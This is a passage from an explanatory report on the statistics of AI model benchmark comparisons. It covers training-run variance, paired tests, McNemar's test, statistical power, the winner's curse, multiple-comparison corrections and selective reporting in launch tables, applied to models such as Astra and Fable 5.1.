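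One model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. If each score is an average of ten runs, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 4 points, so the hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

### Why a release rests on one training run

Even ten evaluation runs per model test only one trained copy of each. Developers of frontier models also have only one copy to test, because a second full training run would cost about as much as the first and produce a model they do not need. Research papers on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, also rely on single training runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does so throughout because of the cost.

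One training run is enough for the claim that a particular model scores higher, since customers will use that exact copy. It is not enough for the claim that a training method is better, which is about all the models the method could produce. Measuring one patient's blood pressure a hundred times gives a precise figure for that patient but says little about how well the drug works in others. For a claim about a method, the squared standard error has an extra term:

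SE² = (variance between items + variance between runs / K) / N + variance between training runs / S

S is the number of training runs, which is 1 for a release. Adding items does not shrink the last term, because a training seed can shift the results on many items together. Estimating that term requires more than one trained model.

### Evidence from smaller models

Researchers have estimated training variation by retraining smaller models, with mixed results. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 pretraining runs at five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. Averages over many benchmarks seem especially stable. *Metadata Conditioning* ran the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, using different data each time. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to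 64.8. The three copies shared the first 90% of their training, so full reruns would probably vary more.

When a conclusion about a method rests on a single benchmark, it can depend on the training seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of a new training step on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds had no effect, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly. The observed share was higher on one question-answering test and lower on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions.

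Estimates of the variation between runs in the later stages of training differ by about a factor of ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between reinforcement learning runs. With that much variation, a developer would need 16 training runs per method to establish a 5-point gain and about 99 to establish a 2-point gain. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model.

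That comparison suggests larger models vary less, but it used three seeds per setting. A standard deviation of 0.5 from three runs could come from a true standard deviation of about 3. And in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by more than the effect of any data or recipe change tested.

None of these studies retrained a frontier model, so they give only a plausible range for how much Astra's scores would vary between training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, two models from the same recipe will usually score within 1.4 points of each other. If it is 5 points, they will usually score within 14. Astra's 23.3-point gain over Sol on AutomationBench exceeds both limits, so it very probably reflects a better recipe, including any extra data or computing power. The 0.4-point gain on LifeSciBench is within both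 limits.

Developers could publish how much a model's scores vary between the last checkpoints of a single training run, an indicator that takes less compute than training with several seeds. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting points and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Late checkpoints therefore help to identify noisy benchmarks, but they do not directly measure the variation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* warns against substituting checkpoint variation for variation between runs when calculating how many seeds to train.

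### Choosing the number of runs under a fixed budget

1. **Define the claim.** Decide whether it covers only these items or all similar ones, and how small a gap would still matter. For a claim about these items alone, 15.7 × (σ/δ)² gives the number of runs.

2. **Run a pilot.** Run the model twice on at least 100 randomly chosen items. If every item is right or wrong, the variance between runs is half the share of items on which the two runs disagree. Subtract it from p(1 − p) to get the variance between items. To compare two models, calculate the variance of their item-by-item differences in one run, then subtract both models' variances between runs.

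3. **Use every available item before repeating any.** At the $14.19 per task that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode, $35,000 buys about 2,500 attempts. With Devstral-2's variances, five runs of 500 items give a standard error of 1.7 points, while 20 runs of 125 items give 3.1.

4. **Add runs until they stop helping.** Divide the variance between runs by the variance between items and multiply by five. That many runs bring the standard error within about 10% of its minimum. For Devstral-2's score the answer is five runs. For a comparison in which data noise is half of prediction noise, it is 20.

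5. **Check whether the test is large enough.** Multiply the minimum standard error of the gap by 2.8. If the result is larger than the smallest gap that matters, the tester needs more items, because extra runs cannot provide 80% power.

6. **Vary the conditions and fix the number of runs in advance.** Spread the runs over different days and machines, and have any AI judge rescore a sample of answers. Fixing the number beforehand prevents the tester from stopping after a lucky run.

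7. **For a claim about a training method, pay for more training runs.** Several seeds of a smaller model, each tested a few times, are better evidence than hundreds of tests of one large model.

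## Testing whether one model beats another

OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering depends on the gaps between Astra's scores and other models' scores. A gap has its own standard error, which depends partly on whether the models tend to succeed on the same items.

### The standard error of a difference

If two models attempted different items, their chance errors are unrelated, and the standard error of the gap is:

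SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If they attempted the same items, the formula has another term:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. It is 1 if the models succeed and fail on the same items, and 0 if one model's result on an item doesn't help predict the other's. The extra term subtracts the error the two scores share because the models were tested on the same items. If both models have the same standard error and r is 0.5, pairing improves precision as much as doubling the number of items.

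Miller calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends that developers publish the gap between each pair of models with its standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In his invented example, Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on 164 coding problems and by 2.7 points on 2,500 multilingual maths questions, while Galleon wins by 2.5 points on 5,000 other maths problems. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, although it is the smallest of the three gaps, because the paired intervals for both of Dreadnought's wins include zero.

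With results for every item, a tester can do the paired test without calculating r:

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each item. With one run per item, the result is 1, 0 or −1.
2. Average these differences to get the gap.
3. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of items to get the standard error.
4. Divide the gap by the standard error to get z. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the gap is significant at the 5% level.

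If the items come in groups, the clustered standard error works here too, with the differences in place of the scores.

### McNemar's exact test

The paired z test relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the models disagree on only a few items. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired right-or-wrong results in 1947, and its exact version needs no bell curve:

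1. Set aside the items that both models got right and those that both got wrong, since they contribute nothing to the gap.
2. Count the items that only A got right (b) and those that only B got right (c).
3. Assume that the models are equally good. Each of the b + c disagreements is then like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either model.
4. Calculate the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c, in either direction. That is the p-value.

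In symbols, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n:

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c)

Here m is the smaller of b and c, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

The first section's invented models scored 80 and 70 on the same 100 items, and the unpaired p-value was about 0.10. Those two scores are compatible with very different item-level results:

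| | Similar strengths | Unrelated strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 56 |
| Only A right | 15 | 24 |
| Only B right | 5 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Correlation r | 0.49 | 0 |
| Paired z | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Exact p-value | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A's lead is significant in the first column but not in the second, although a release announcement would show 80% and 70% in both cases.

McNemar's test requires one run per item. If each model has several runs per item, the tester should average them for each item, as for a single score, and then use the paired z test.

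### Astra's leads on DeepSWE

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original software tasks from 91 open-source projects. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 74.1% on DeepSWE version 1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 67.4%.

If each model attempted each task once, the standard errors are 4.1 points for Astra, 4.2 for Sol and 4.4 for Fable 5.1. Astra's 1.4-point lead over Sol has an unpaired standard error of 5.9 points, so z is only 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.7 between their task results would raise z only to 0.4. Astra's 6.7-point lead over Fable 5.1 is harder to judge, because z rises from 1.1 without pairing to 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.0 at 0.7.

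The models made several attempts at each task. Datacurve, which created DeepSWE, runs the full set of tasks four times for each configuration on its leaderboard. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists that leaderboard as the source of Astra's 74.1%. Fable 5.1's 67.4% matches the five-trial average in Anthropic's system card.

The benefit of these extra runs depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between runs. The previous section found shares of about a quarter and a half for one model in two harnesses. With a quarter, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 looks like this:

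| Correlation between single-run scores | One run each: SE and z | Four and five runs: SE and z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points, 1.1 | 5.4 points, 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points, 1.6 | 3.3 points, 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 points, 2.0 | 2.0 points, 3.4 |

The lead is significant if the correlation is above about 0.49. If half the variance comes from differences between runs, a correlation of 0.29 is enough. The announcement gives neither the correlation nor the item-level results, so readers cannot tell whether the lead is significant. The lead over Sol is not significant in either case. Even with four runs of each model and a correlation of 0.7, z is only 0.7.

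Two runs of the same model suggest how high the correlation can get. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard maths problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. It therefore solved four problems both times and a different two in each run, a correlation of 0.62. Two different models would normally agree less than a model agrees with itself, so 0.7 looks high for Astra and Fable 5.1. However, the FrontierMath result is a small sample from a different kind of test.

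The answer also depends on whether the claim extends beyond the 113 tasks. If it covers only these tasks, only the variation between runs matters. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 then has a z of 3.3 if that variation makes up half of the variance, and 4.7 if it makes up a quarter. Astra's lead over Sol has a z below 1, so four runs of each model do not establish that Astra is better than Sol even on these tasks.

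DeepSWE's published error bars aren't enough to establish the wider claim about software engineering. The first leaderboard, in *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, listed GPT-5.5 at 70% ± 4 points. The simple formula gives the same interval if all 452 attempts are treated as independent, but there were four attempts at each task, so the interval is probably too narrow. According to Epoch, the current leaderboard's intervals show only variation from run to run.

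Datacurve publishes the individual attempts behind its leaderboard (*DeepSWE v1.1*, 2026), so outsiders can run paired tests on the models on it. These records don't include Anthropic's five trials of Fable 5.1.

The difference in testers may matter more than chance. LLM Reference lists a July result from Anthropic of 68.8% over five trials, probably for Claude Opus 5, while OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 73.7%. If both figures are for Opus 5, changing the tester and setup moved its score by 4.9 points, most of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports that DeepSWE's hidden tests failed some of Fable 5.1's solutions for being more thorough than the task required. Other models may have lost points the same way. A paired test would not correct for either problem.

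### Four problems on FrontierMath

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra scores 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* supports the second section's inference from the scores that the test has 41 problems. The tier has 43 problems, but Epoch's standard results leave out the two public ones. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit, so the scores match 40 and 36 problems solved.

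OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs. If each score comes from a single run, the reader can work out McNemar's test without item-level results, because Astra failed only one problem. If Fable 5.1 also failed that problem, the disagreements split 4 to 0 and p is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. If Fable 5.1 solved it, they split 5 to 1 and p is 0.219. Astra's lead is not significant in either case.

The same reasoning works for the other models in the row:

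| Rival | Problems solved | p if the rival also failed Astra's missed problem | p if the rival solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | 36 | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 34 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is significant in both columns, but whether its lead over Sol is significant depends on one problem. Sol's row is also less certain than the others because its score does not quite match a whole number of problems out of 34. The score may be an average over several runs, in which case McNemar's test would not apply.

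Unlike the exact test, the paired z test would have made Fable 5.1's result look significant. With a 4-to-0 split, z is 2.1 and p is about 0.04, but p is that low only because the bell curve is a poor approximation for four disagreements. Some statisticians consider the exact test too cautious and prefer a variant called mid-p, which gives the observed split half weight. This lowers the exact test's p-value to 0.0625, which is still above the usual limit.

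Even a perfect score would not have made Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 statistically significant. Astra would have solved 41 problems to Fable 5.1's 36, and with all five disagreements in Astra's favour, p would have been 0.0625. Fable 5.1 left too few problems unsolved for any model to significantly outperform it on this test in a single run. Four disagreements can also easily arise between runs of the same model, as they did between GPT-5 Pro's two runs.

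One pass through these 41 problems is too small a test to separate Astra from Fable 5.1, which does not make them equally good.

### How large a gap a test can detect

A tester can calculate before running anything whether a benchmark is large enough. Miller's formula for the number of items is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gap the test should be able to detect, and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable difference, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap.

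A comparison between Astra and Sol on DeepSWE's 113 tasks has a minimum detectable difference of about 12 points, assuming one run per task and a correlation of 0.5. The next table shows how many tasks would be needed to detect smaller gaps. The last column again assumes that a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs.

| True gap | Tasks needed, one run each | Tasks needed, four runs each |
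|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 110 | 70 |
| 6.7 points | 340 | 210 |
| 1.4 points | 7,800 | 4,900 |
| 0.3 points | 170,000 | 110,000 |

The last two gaps are Astra's leads over Sol and over Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the second-highest score in the row. To be "the best model", Astra has to beat Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the true gap between them is as small as the observed one, DeepSWE would need to be more than 900 times its present size to support the claim on its own.

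Repeating the same tasks can lower the minimum detectable difference only so far. In one of Miller's examples, going from one run to ten on a 198-question benchmark lowers it from 13.2 points to 7.5. For Astra and Sol on DeepSWE, the minimum detectable difference would still be about 8 points even with unlimited runs. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which in another of his examples is about enough to detect a 3-point gap.

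In June, Datacurve's average cost for Fable 5 at maximum effort was $21.63 per attempt. At that rate, a single run of a benchmark with 1,000 long software tasks would cost about $22,000, and writing the tasks by hand would probably cost much more. Small benchmarks are often a reasonable compromise, but they can distinguish only models that are far apart in performance.

When a test has low power, its significant results are also misleading, because they greatly exaggerate the true difference and can favour the wrong model. Suppose Astra's true lead over Sol is 1.4 points and a tester runs each model once on the 113 tasks. To be significant, the measured gap would have to exceed 8 points, almost six times the true lead. That would happen in only about 6% of repetitions, and about one in six of those significant results would favour Sol.

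Revising a benchmark can also shift scores by more than the gap between two models. When Datacurve updated DeepSWE from version 1 to version 1.1, it kept the tasks but changed how agents ran and how it graded their work, and it removed some unreliable tests. Ten configurations ran on both versions, and their scores moved by a median of 2.7 points and a maximum of 9.1. Some of that movement is ordinary variation between runs, but the median change was about twice Astra's lead over Sol.

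### The gain on Terminal-Bench Science

In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and Fable 5 scores 24.7%. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 21.4%, the figure from the public leaderboard, which uses three attempts per task. Anthropic's 24.7% is better for comparing the two models because Anthropic tested both itself, with ten attempts at each of the 70 tasks.

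The gain is 27.9 points, and Anthropic puts the standard error of each score at 3.5 to 4.5 points. The table makes increasingly unfavourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, both standard errors at 4.5 points | 6.4 points | 4.4 |
| Unpaired, as if each model had made only one attempt per task | 7.9 points | 3.5 |
| Exactly opposite strengths (r = −1), both standard errors at 4.5 points | 9.0 points | 3.1 |

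The last assumption is highly implausible for two successive versions of a model, but even under it the gain is significant, with a p-value of about 0.002. No information about individual tasks could overturn that result. Under the previous section's more pessimistic estimate, two training runs of the same recipe would usually score within 14 points of each other, and the gain is about twice that.

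Fable 5's safeguards probably don't explain much of it. When they interrupted a biology task, Opus 5 took over, and Opus 5 alone scored 29.0% on the benchmark, slightly more than Fable 5.

The same standard errors help assess Astra's 12-point lead over Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, which was borderline significant without pairing (see the second section). If Astra's standard error is also 4.5 points, a correlation of 0.08 between the two models' average scores on each task would be enough to make the lead significant. The correlation is usually far higher because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each company ran its own model, so a difference in setup could still explain the lead.

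Readers who put published standard errors into these formulas should check which sources of uncertainty those errors include. Anthropic says that the standard errors on Terminal-Bench Science are roughly double those on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a similar benchmark with 66 tasks, and attributes most of the uncertainty to the tasks. Models solve two thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20%. But the standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 1.6 to 2 points, match what the simple formula gives for 660 or 990 independent attempts. If Anthropic calculated them that way, they are too small for a claim about similar tasks in general, and much of the difference between the two benchmarks' errors comes from the choice of formula.

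### Choosing a model without a verdict

Significance tests don't help a software team that has to choose a model today. The team can't wait for a benchmark with 7,800 tasks, and if two models cost the same, the one with the higher score is the better bet whatever the p-value. A significance test limits how often people announce differences that don't exist, but the team's aim is to get the most work done.

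An estimate is more useful to such a team. Astra leads Sol on DeepSWE by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +7.8 given four runs per model, a correlation of 0.5 and a quarter of the variance from runs. A large advantage for either model is therefore unlikely.

The team can also calculate how much success rate it should expect to lose with each choice. If every possible gap between the models seemed equally plausible before the test, there is now about a two-in-three chance that Astra is better than Sol at such tasks. Because Sol may still be better, choosing Astra would lose the team 0.7 points of success rate on average. Choosing Sol would lose 2.1 points. At equal prices, the team should choose Astra. If it delegates 10,000 tasks a year, 0.7 points is about 70 tasks, which is the most failures that further testing could prevent per year on average.

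These figures somewhat overstate the case for Astra. A 30-point gap between successive models is much less plausible beforehand than a 1-point gap, and accounting for this would pull the estimate towards zero. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, which is another reason for caution.

On FrontierMath, the same approach gives a clearer answer than the significance test. If any split of the disagreements between Astra and Fable 5.1 seemed equally plausible before the test, the probability that Astra is better at such problems is 97% for a 4 to 0 split and 94% for a 5 to 1 split. Someone choosing a model for research mathematics would have good reason to prefer Astra, even though the p-value is above 0.05.

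When prices differ, the model with the highest score can be the wrong choice even if its lead is real. On DeepSWE in June, Fable 5 at maximum effort solved 70% of tasks at $21.63 per attempt, and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting solved 67% at $7.23. Using Fable 5 for 100 tasks would cost $1,440 more and solve about three more, or $480 for each extra success. If the true gap were 10 points, near the upper end of what the published intervals allow, each extra success would cost $144. A team that values a solved task at less than $144 can therefore choose GPT-5.5 without knowing which model solves more tasks.

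OpenAI's statement that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date" is a factual claim, and a two-in-three chance that Astra beats one rival on one benchmark is weak support for it. Other benchmarks can also change the best guess about which model is better. Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, but Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that on 16 September, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on an index that combines software engineering benchmarks.

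## Correcting for selective reporting and many comparisons

The p-values and intervals for Astra's leads assume that the developer decided what to compare before seeing any scores. In practice, a developer can still make at least five choices afterwards:

- which benchmarks to show
- which rivals to include
- which effort setting to report
- which run, or which version of the model, to report
- when to stop testing

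A developer who makes these choices after seeing the scores tends to pick results inflated by luck, and ordinary error bars do not account for this. Meta's Llama 4, a family of models from 2025, is an extreme case. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said in an interview that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which means no customer could have used a single model with all of those scores.

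### The highest score at any effort setting

OpenAI notes under the Astra table that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". If a model is equally good at five effort settings, its five scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will exceed the true score by 1.16 standard errors on average. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two settings and 1.54 for ten.

The standard error here covers only the noise that the settings do not share, which is mostly variation between runs. All five settings face the same items, so an easy set raises all five scores together and does not widen the gap between the best and the rest. If each setting had four runs and a quarter of the variance came from runs, the standard error on DeepSWE's 113 tasks would be about 1.0 point. Picking the best of five settings would then add 1.2 points on average, which is four times Astra's lead over Gemini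 3.8 Flash on this benchmark and almost as large as its lead over Sol.

The bias from reporting only the best result is largest when the settings are equally good. If one setting is clearly better, it will nearly always score highest, and luck will matter little. Astra's six results on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter look more like results from equally good settings, because they are close together and the best did not come from the highest setting. The published 99.9% is 1.6 points above their average, and some of that gap may be luck.

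Reporting a maximum does not inflate the score if the developer fixed the setting in advance, as Anthropic did by making maximum effort the default for Fable 5's tests. A developer can also rerun the best setting and publish only the new result, which removes the luck of the first run. Or it can give every model the same number of settings and runs, so that the inflation roughly cancels when the models are compared. The inflation may well cancel between Astra and Sol, since OpenAI's note covers both, but this is doubtful for comparisons with rivals' scores that OpenAI took from elsewhere, because some of those may come from a single setting.

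The effort setting a developer reports can change the size of a model's lead. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 gives its FrontierCode 2.0 score at the xhigh setting, which is 6.3 points above GPT-6 Astra's. Using its score at maximum effort would have reduced the lead to 2.9 points.

Even an unbiased estimate of the maximum score would not describe the performance many customers get. Artificial Analysis lists medium as Astra's default effort level. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 24 points lower at medium than at max.

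### The winner's curse

The same bias affects a ranking of models, even if the tester fixed every setting beforehand. The model in first place is more likely than the others to have had good luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes this overstatement from regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. The 0.7 points that a software team should expect to lose by choosing Astra over Sol (see the previous section) are an example of regret.

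*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops a correction that can be tried on the DeepSWE row, where Astra is first with 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash is second with 73.8%. The calculation assumes independent errors of 1.0 point for every model, which is reasonable only for a claim about these 113 tasks.

1. Pick a candidate for Astra's true score and draw the bell curve of the results it could produce.
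2. Cut off the part of the curve below 73.8, because Astra would not have come first with a lower score.
3. Find the candidate for which half of the remaining curve lies above 74.1. This is the corrected estimate, 72.0%.
4. For a 95% interval, find the candidates for which 2.5% and 97.5% of the remaining curve lie above 74.1. These are 61.7% and 75.7%.

The ordinary interval is 72.1% to 76.1%. The corrected interval is much wider because a winner that barely cleared the cut-off could have almost any lower true score. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first builds a wide interval that accounts for the number of competitors, then applies the correction within it. For Astra, the hybrid method gives an estimate of 72.1% and an interval of 70.8% to 75.8%.

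The hybrid interval is correct on average over all the models that might have won. The wider interval is also correct on average over just the cases where Astra wins. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval never quite reduces to the ordinary one, even when the winner is far ahead.

A corrected estimate of 72% does not show that Astra is behind Gemini, because Gemini's 73.8% is also a selected result. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to every position in a league table, since high-ranked scores tend to be too high and low-ranked ones too low.

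The correction is close to zero when the winner is far ahead. Astra leads the runner-up on AutomationBench by 10 points, so the correction would be less than 0.1 points even if each model's score had a standard error of 4 points.

Andrews and colleagues found a similar case in a trial of job training at 13 American sites. The programme in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the government tried to copy it at 12 other sites, earnings fell by $1,135 on average, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high almost 90% of the time, typically by nearly $2,000. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites in the trial that correcting for this bias, known as the winner's curse, changed its estimate by at most $3, so the programme probably did work better there.

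Another remedy is to choose the winner with half of the data and estimate its score with the other half. In the job-training simulations, this led to worse choices, which lowered the average benefit of the chosen site by about a quarter. Model testers have an easier option, which is to choose with all the data and then run the winner again. New runs on the same items correct only for lucky runs, so a claim about similar tasks in general also needs new items.

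### Many comparisons

If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level finds a significant gap one time in twenty. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false win rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. A false win is equally likely to favour either model, so the chance of at least one for the developer's own model is about 40%.

The table shows an invented comparison of models A and B on six benchmarks, sorted by p-value. The last two columns give the limits for two standard corrections.

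| Benchmark | A | B | SE of gap | p | Holm limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71.6 | 65.0 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Maths | 88.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Law | 64.9 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Browsing | 58.2 | 50.0 | 4.0 | 0.040 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Medicine | 62.5 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Long documents | 80.0 | 81.0 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

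Without a correction, A has four significant wins. Sture Holm's 1979 method compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit. Coding passes and maths fails, so A has one significant win. The method keeps the chance of any false win at 5% or less, even if the benchmarks are related.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared wins that are false. The limits on p for successive rows are 0.05 × 1/6, 0.05 × 2/6 and so on. The tester finds the last row in which p is within its limit and accepts that row and every row above it. Here that row is law, so A has three wins. The method guarantees the limit on the false discovery rate if the comparisons are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

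Holm's method suits an announcement that highlights individual wins, because even one false win would mislead readers. In OpenAI's table, 27 rows include another company's model, so the strongest lead would need a p-value below 0.0019 to be significant. Controlling the false discovery rate is better for picking out areas of a long table to test further.

Some claims need no correction for multiple comparisons. If a developer names one coding benchmark in advance as the test of its coding claim, results in biology have no bearing on that claim. A claim that a model is the best of several also needs no correction if the model must beat every rival significantly, because one lucky win is not enough to support it.

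### Results that stay unpublished

The corrections work only if the tester counts every comparison, including unpublished ones. Suppose two equally good models take 60 benchmarks, the standard error of each gap is 3 points, and one developer publishes only the 20 results most favorable to its model. That model will typically lead on all 20, by a little over 3 points on average. A reader who took those 20 for the full set would calculate that an equally good model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of leading on all of them.

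*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates the effect of selective reporting on real data, using a "method" for classifying time series that simply throws away the first quarter of each series. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets shown because the authors had picked those 20 to make it look good. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that selecting from 66 datasets made the weaker of two well-known algorithms look better, with a p-value of about 0.0026.

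Readers of a launch table rarely know how many benchmarks the developer ran, but they can check whether rival models are missing. OpenAI's coding table omits Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, for which Meta had reported 75.4% on DeepSWE, 1.3 points above Astra. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta released the model on 2 September, one day before Astra's launch, and two days later its score was still not on the public leaderboard. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* adds that the score came from a "max reasoning" setting that Meta was holding back for more safety tests.

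OpenAI therefore had defensible reasons to leave the model out, and a 1.3-point gap is too small to show which model is better. But the claim "the best model for software engineering to date" also covers models released the day before. Meta was selective too. Its *Muse Spark* page compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but not with Fable 5.1, which led Muse Spark 66 to 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

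A dash in place of a score can have the same effect as leaving out a model's column. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's best computer use model", but Fable 5.1 has no score in any of the table's three computer-use rows. The OSWorld 2.0 score may be missing for a good reason, since according to a footnote Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading. OpenAI gives no reason for the other two missing scores.

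The full table includes the five rows in which Astra trails, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scores 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. The text is more selective. In it, OpenAI claims new records in maths and science but never mentions that exam, as Zeeb (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*.

### Which benchmarks developers show

The broadest study of benchmark choices, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), recorded all 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases analysed. Developers also varied in what they said a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench, a coding test,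 appeared under a coding label only 53.7% of the time.

These figures show that developers have a lot of freedom, but not that they abuse it. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were published in 2025, so developers had little time to adopt them. The study also left out system cards, where developers may report more.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026, including their system cards, and counted 26 public coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench appeared in 34 releases, SWE-bench Pro in 20 and DeepSWE in 18. Eight benchmarks appeared only once. Coding results are therefore easier to compare than the 2025 study suggests, at least for readers who open the system card.

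Neither study follows individual benchmarks from one release to the next, so they don't show how often developers drop a test after a bad result. Developers drop some tests because they have become too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on the older tests MMLU and MATH-500, which the strongest models have nearly mastered, but warns that a developer may also omit a benchmark for strategic reasons. An auditor can compare a developer's last two tables, list the benchmarks that are missing from the newer one, and check whether the old scores were already near the ceiling. Dropping a benchmark needs more explanation if the old score was 60% than if it was 97%.

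In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of selective reporting and of training aimed at particular benchmarks. They estimated models' abilities twice, first from nine benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported, then from ten that none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37.

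This is mild evidence against large distortions across the industry. With 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also cannot detect a developer hiding a bad result on a benchmark that a competitor reports, because that benchmark still counts as reported. Google DeepMind, one of the developers concerned, funded the work.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who checks the p-value during a test and stops once it falls below 0.05 gets extra chances of a false positive. With five checks at equal intervals, the false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that with unlimited checks, a false positive is eventually certain. Repeating a benchmark only after a disappointing score creates a similar bias.

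The simplest solution is to fix the number of items and runs in advance. Zhou and colleagues use a method based on imaginary bets, which lets the tester stop at any time. To compare models A and B this way, the tester could start with $1 and bet on each item that only one model solves. The money is multiplied by 1.4 if A solves the item and by 0.6 if B does. When the models are equally good, these bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every item and declare a win for A as soon as the money reaches $20.

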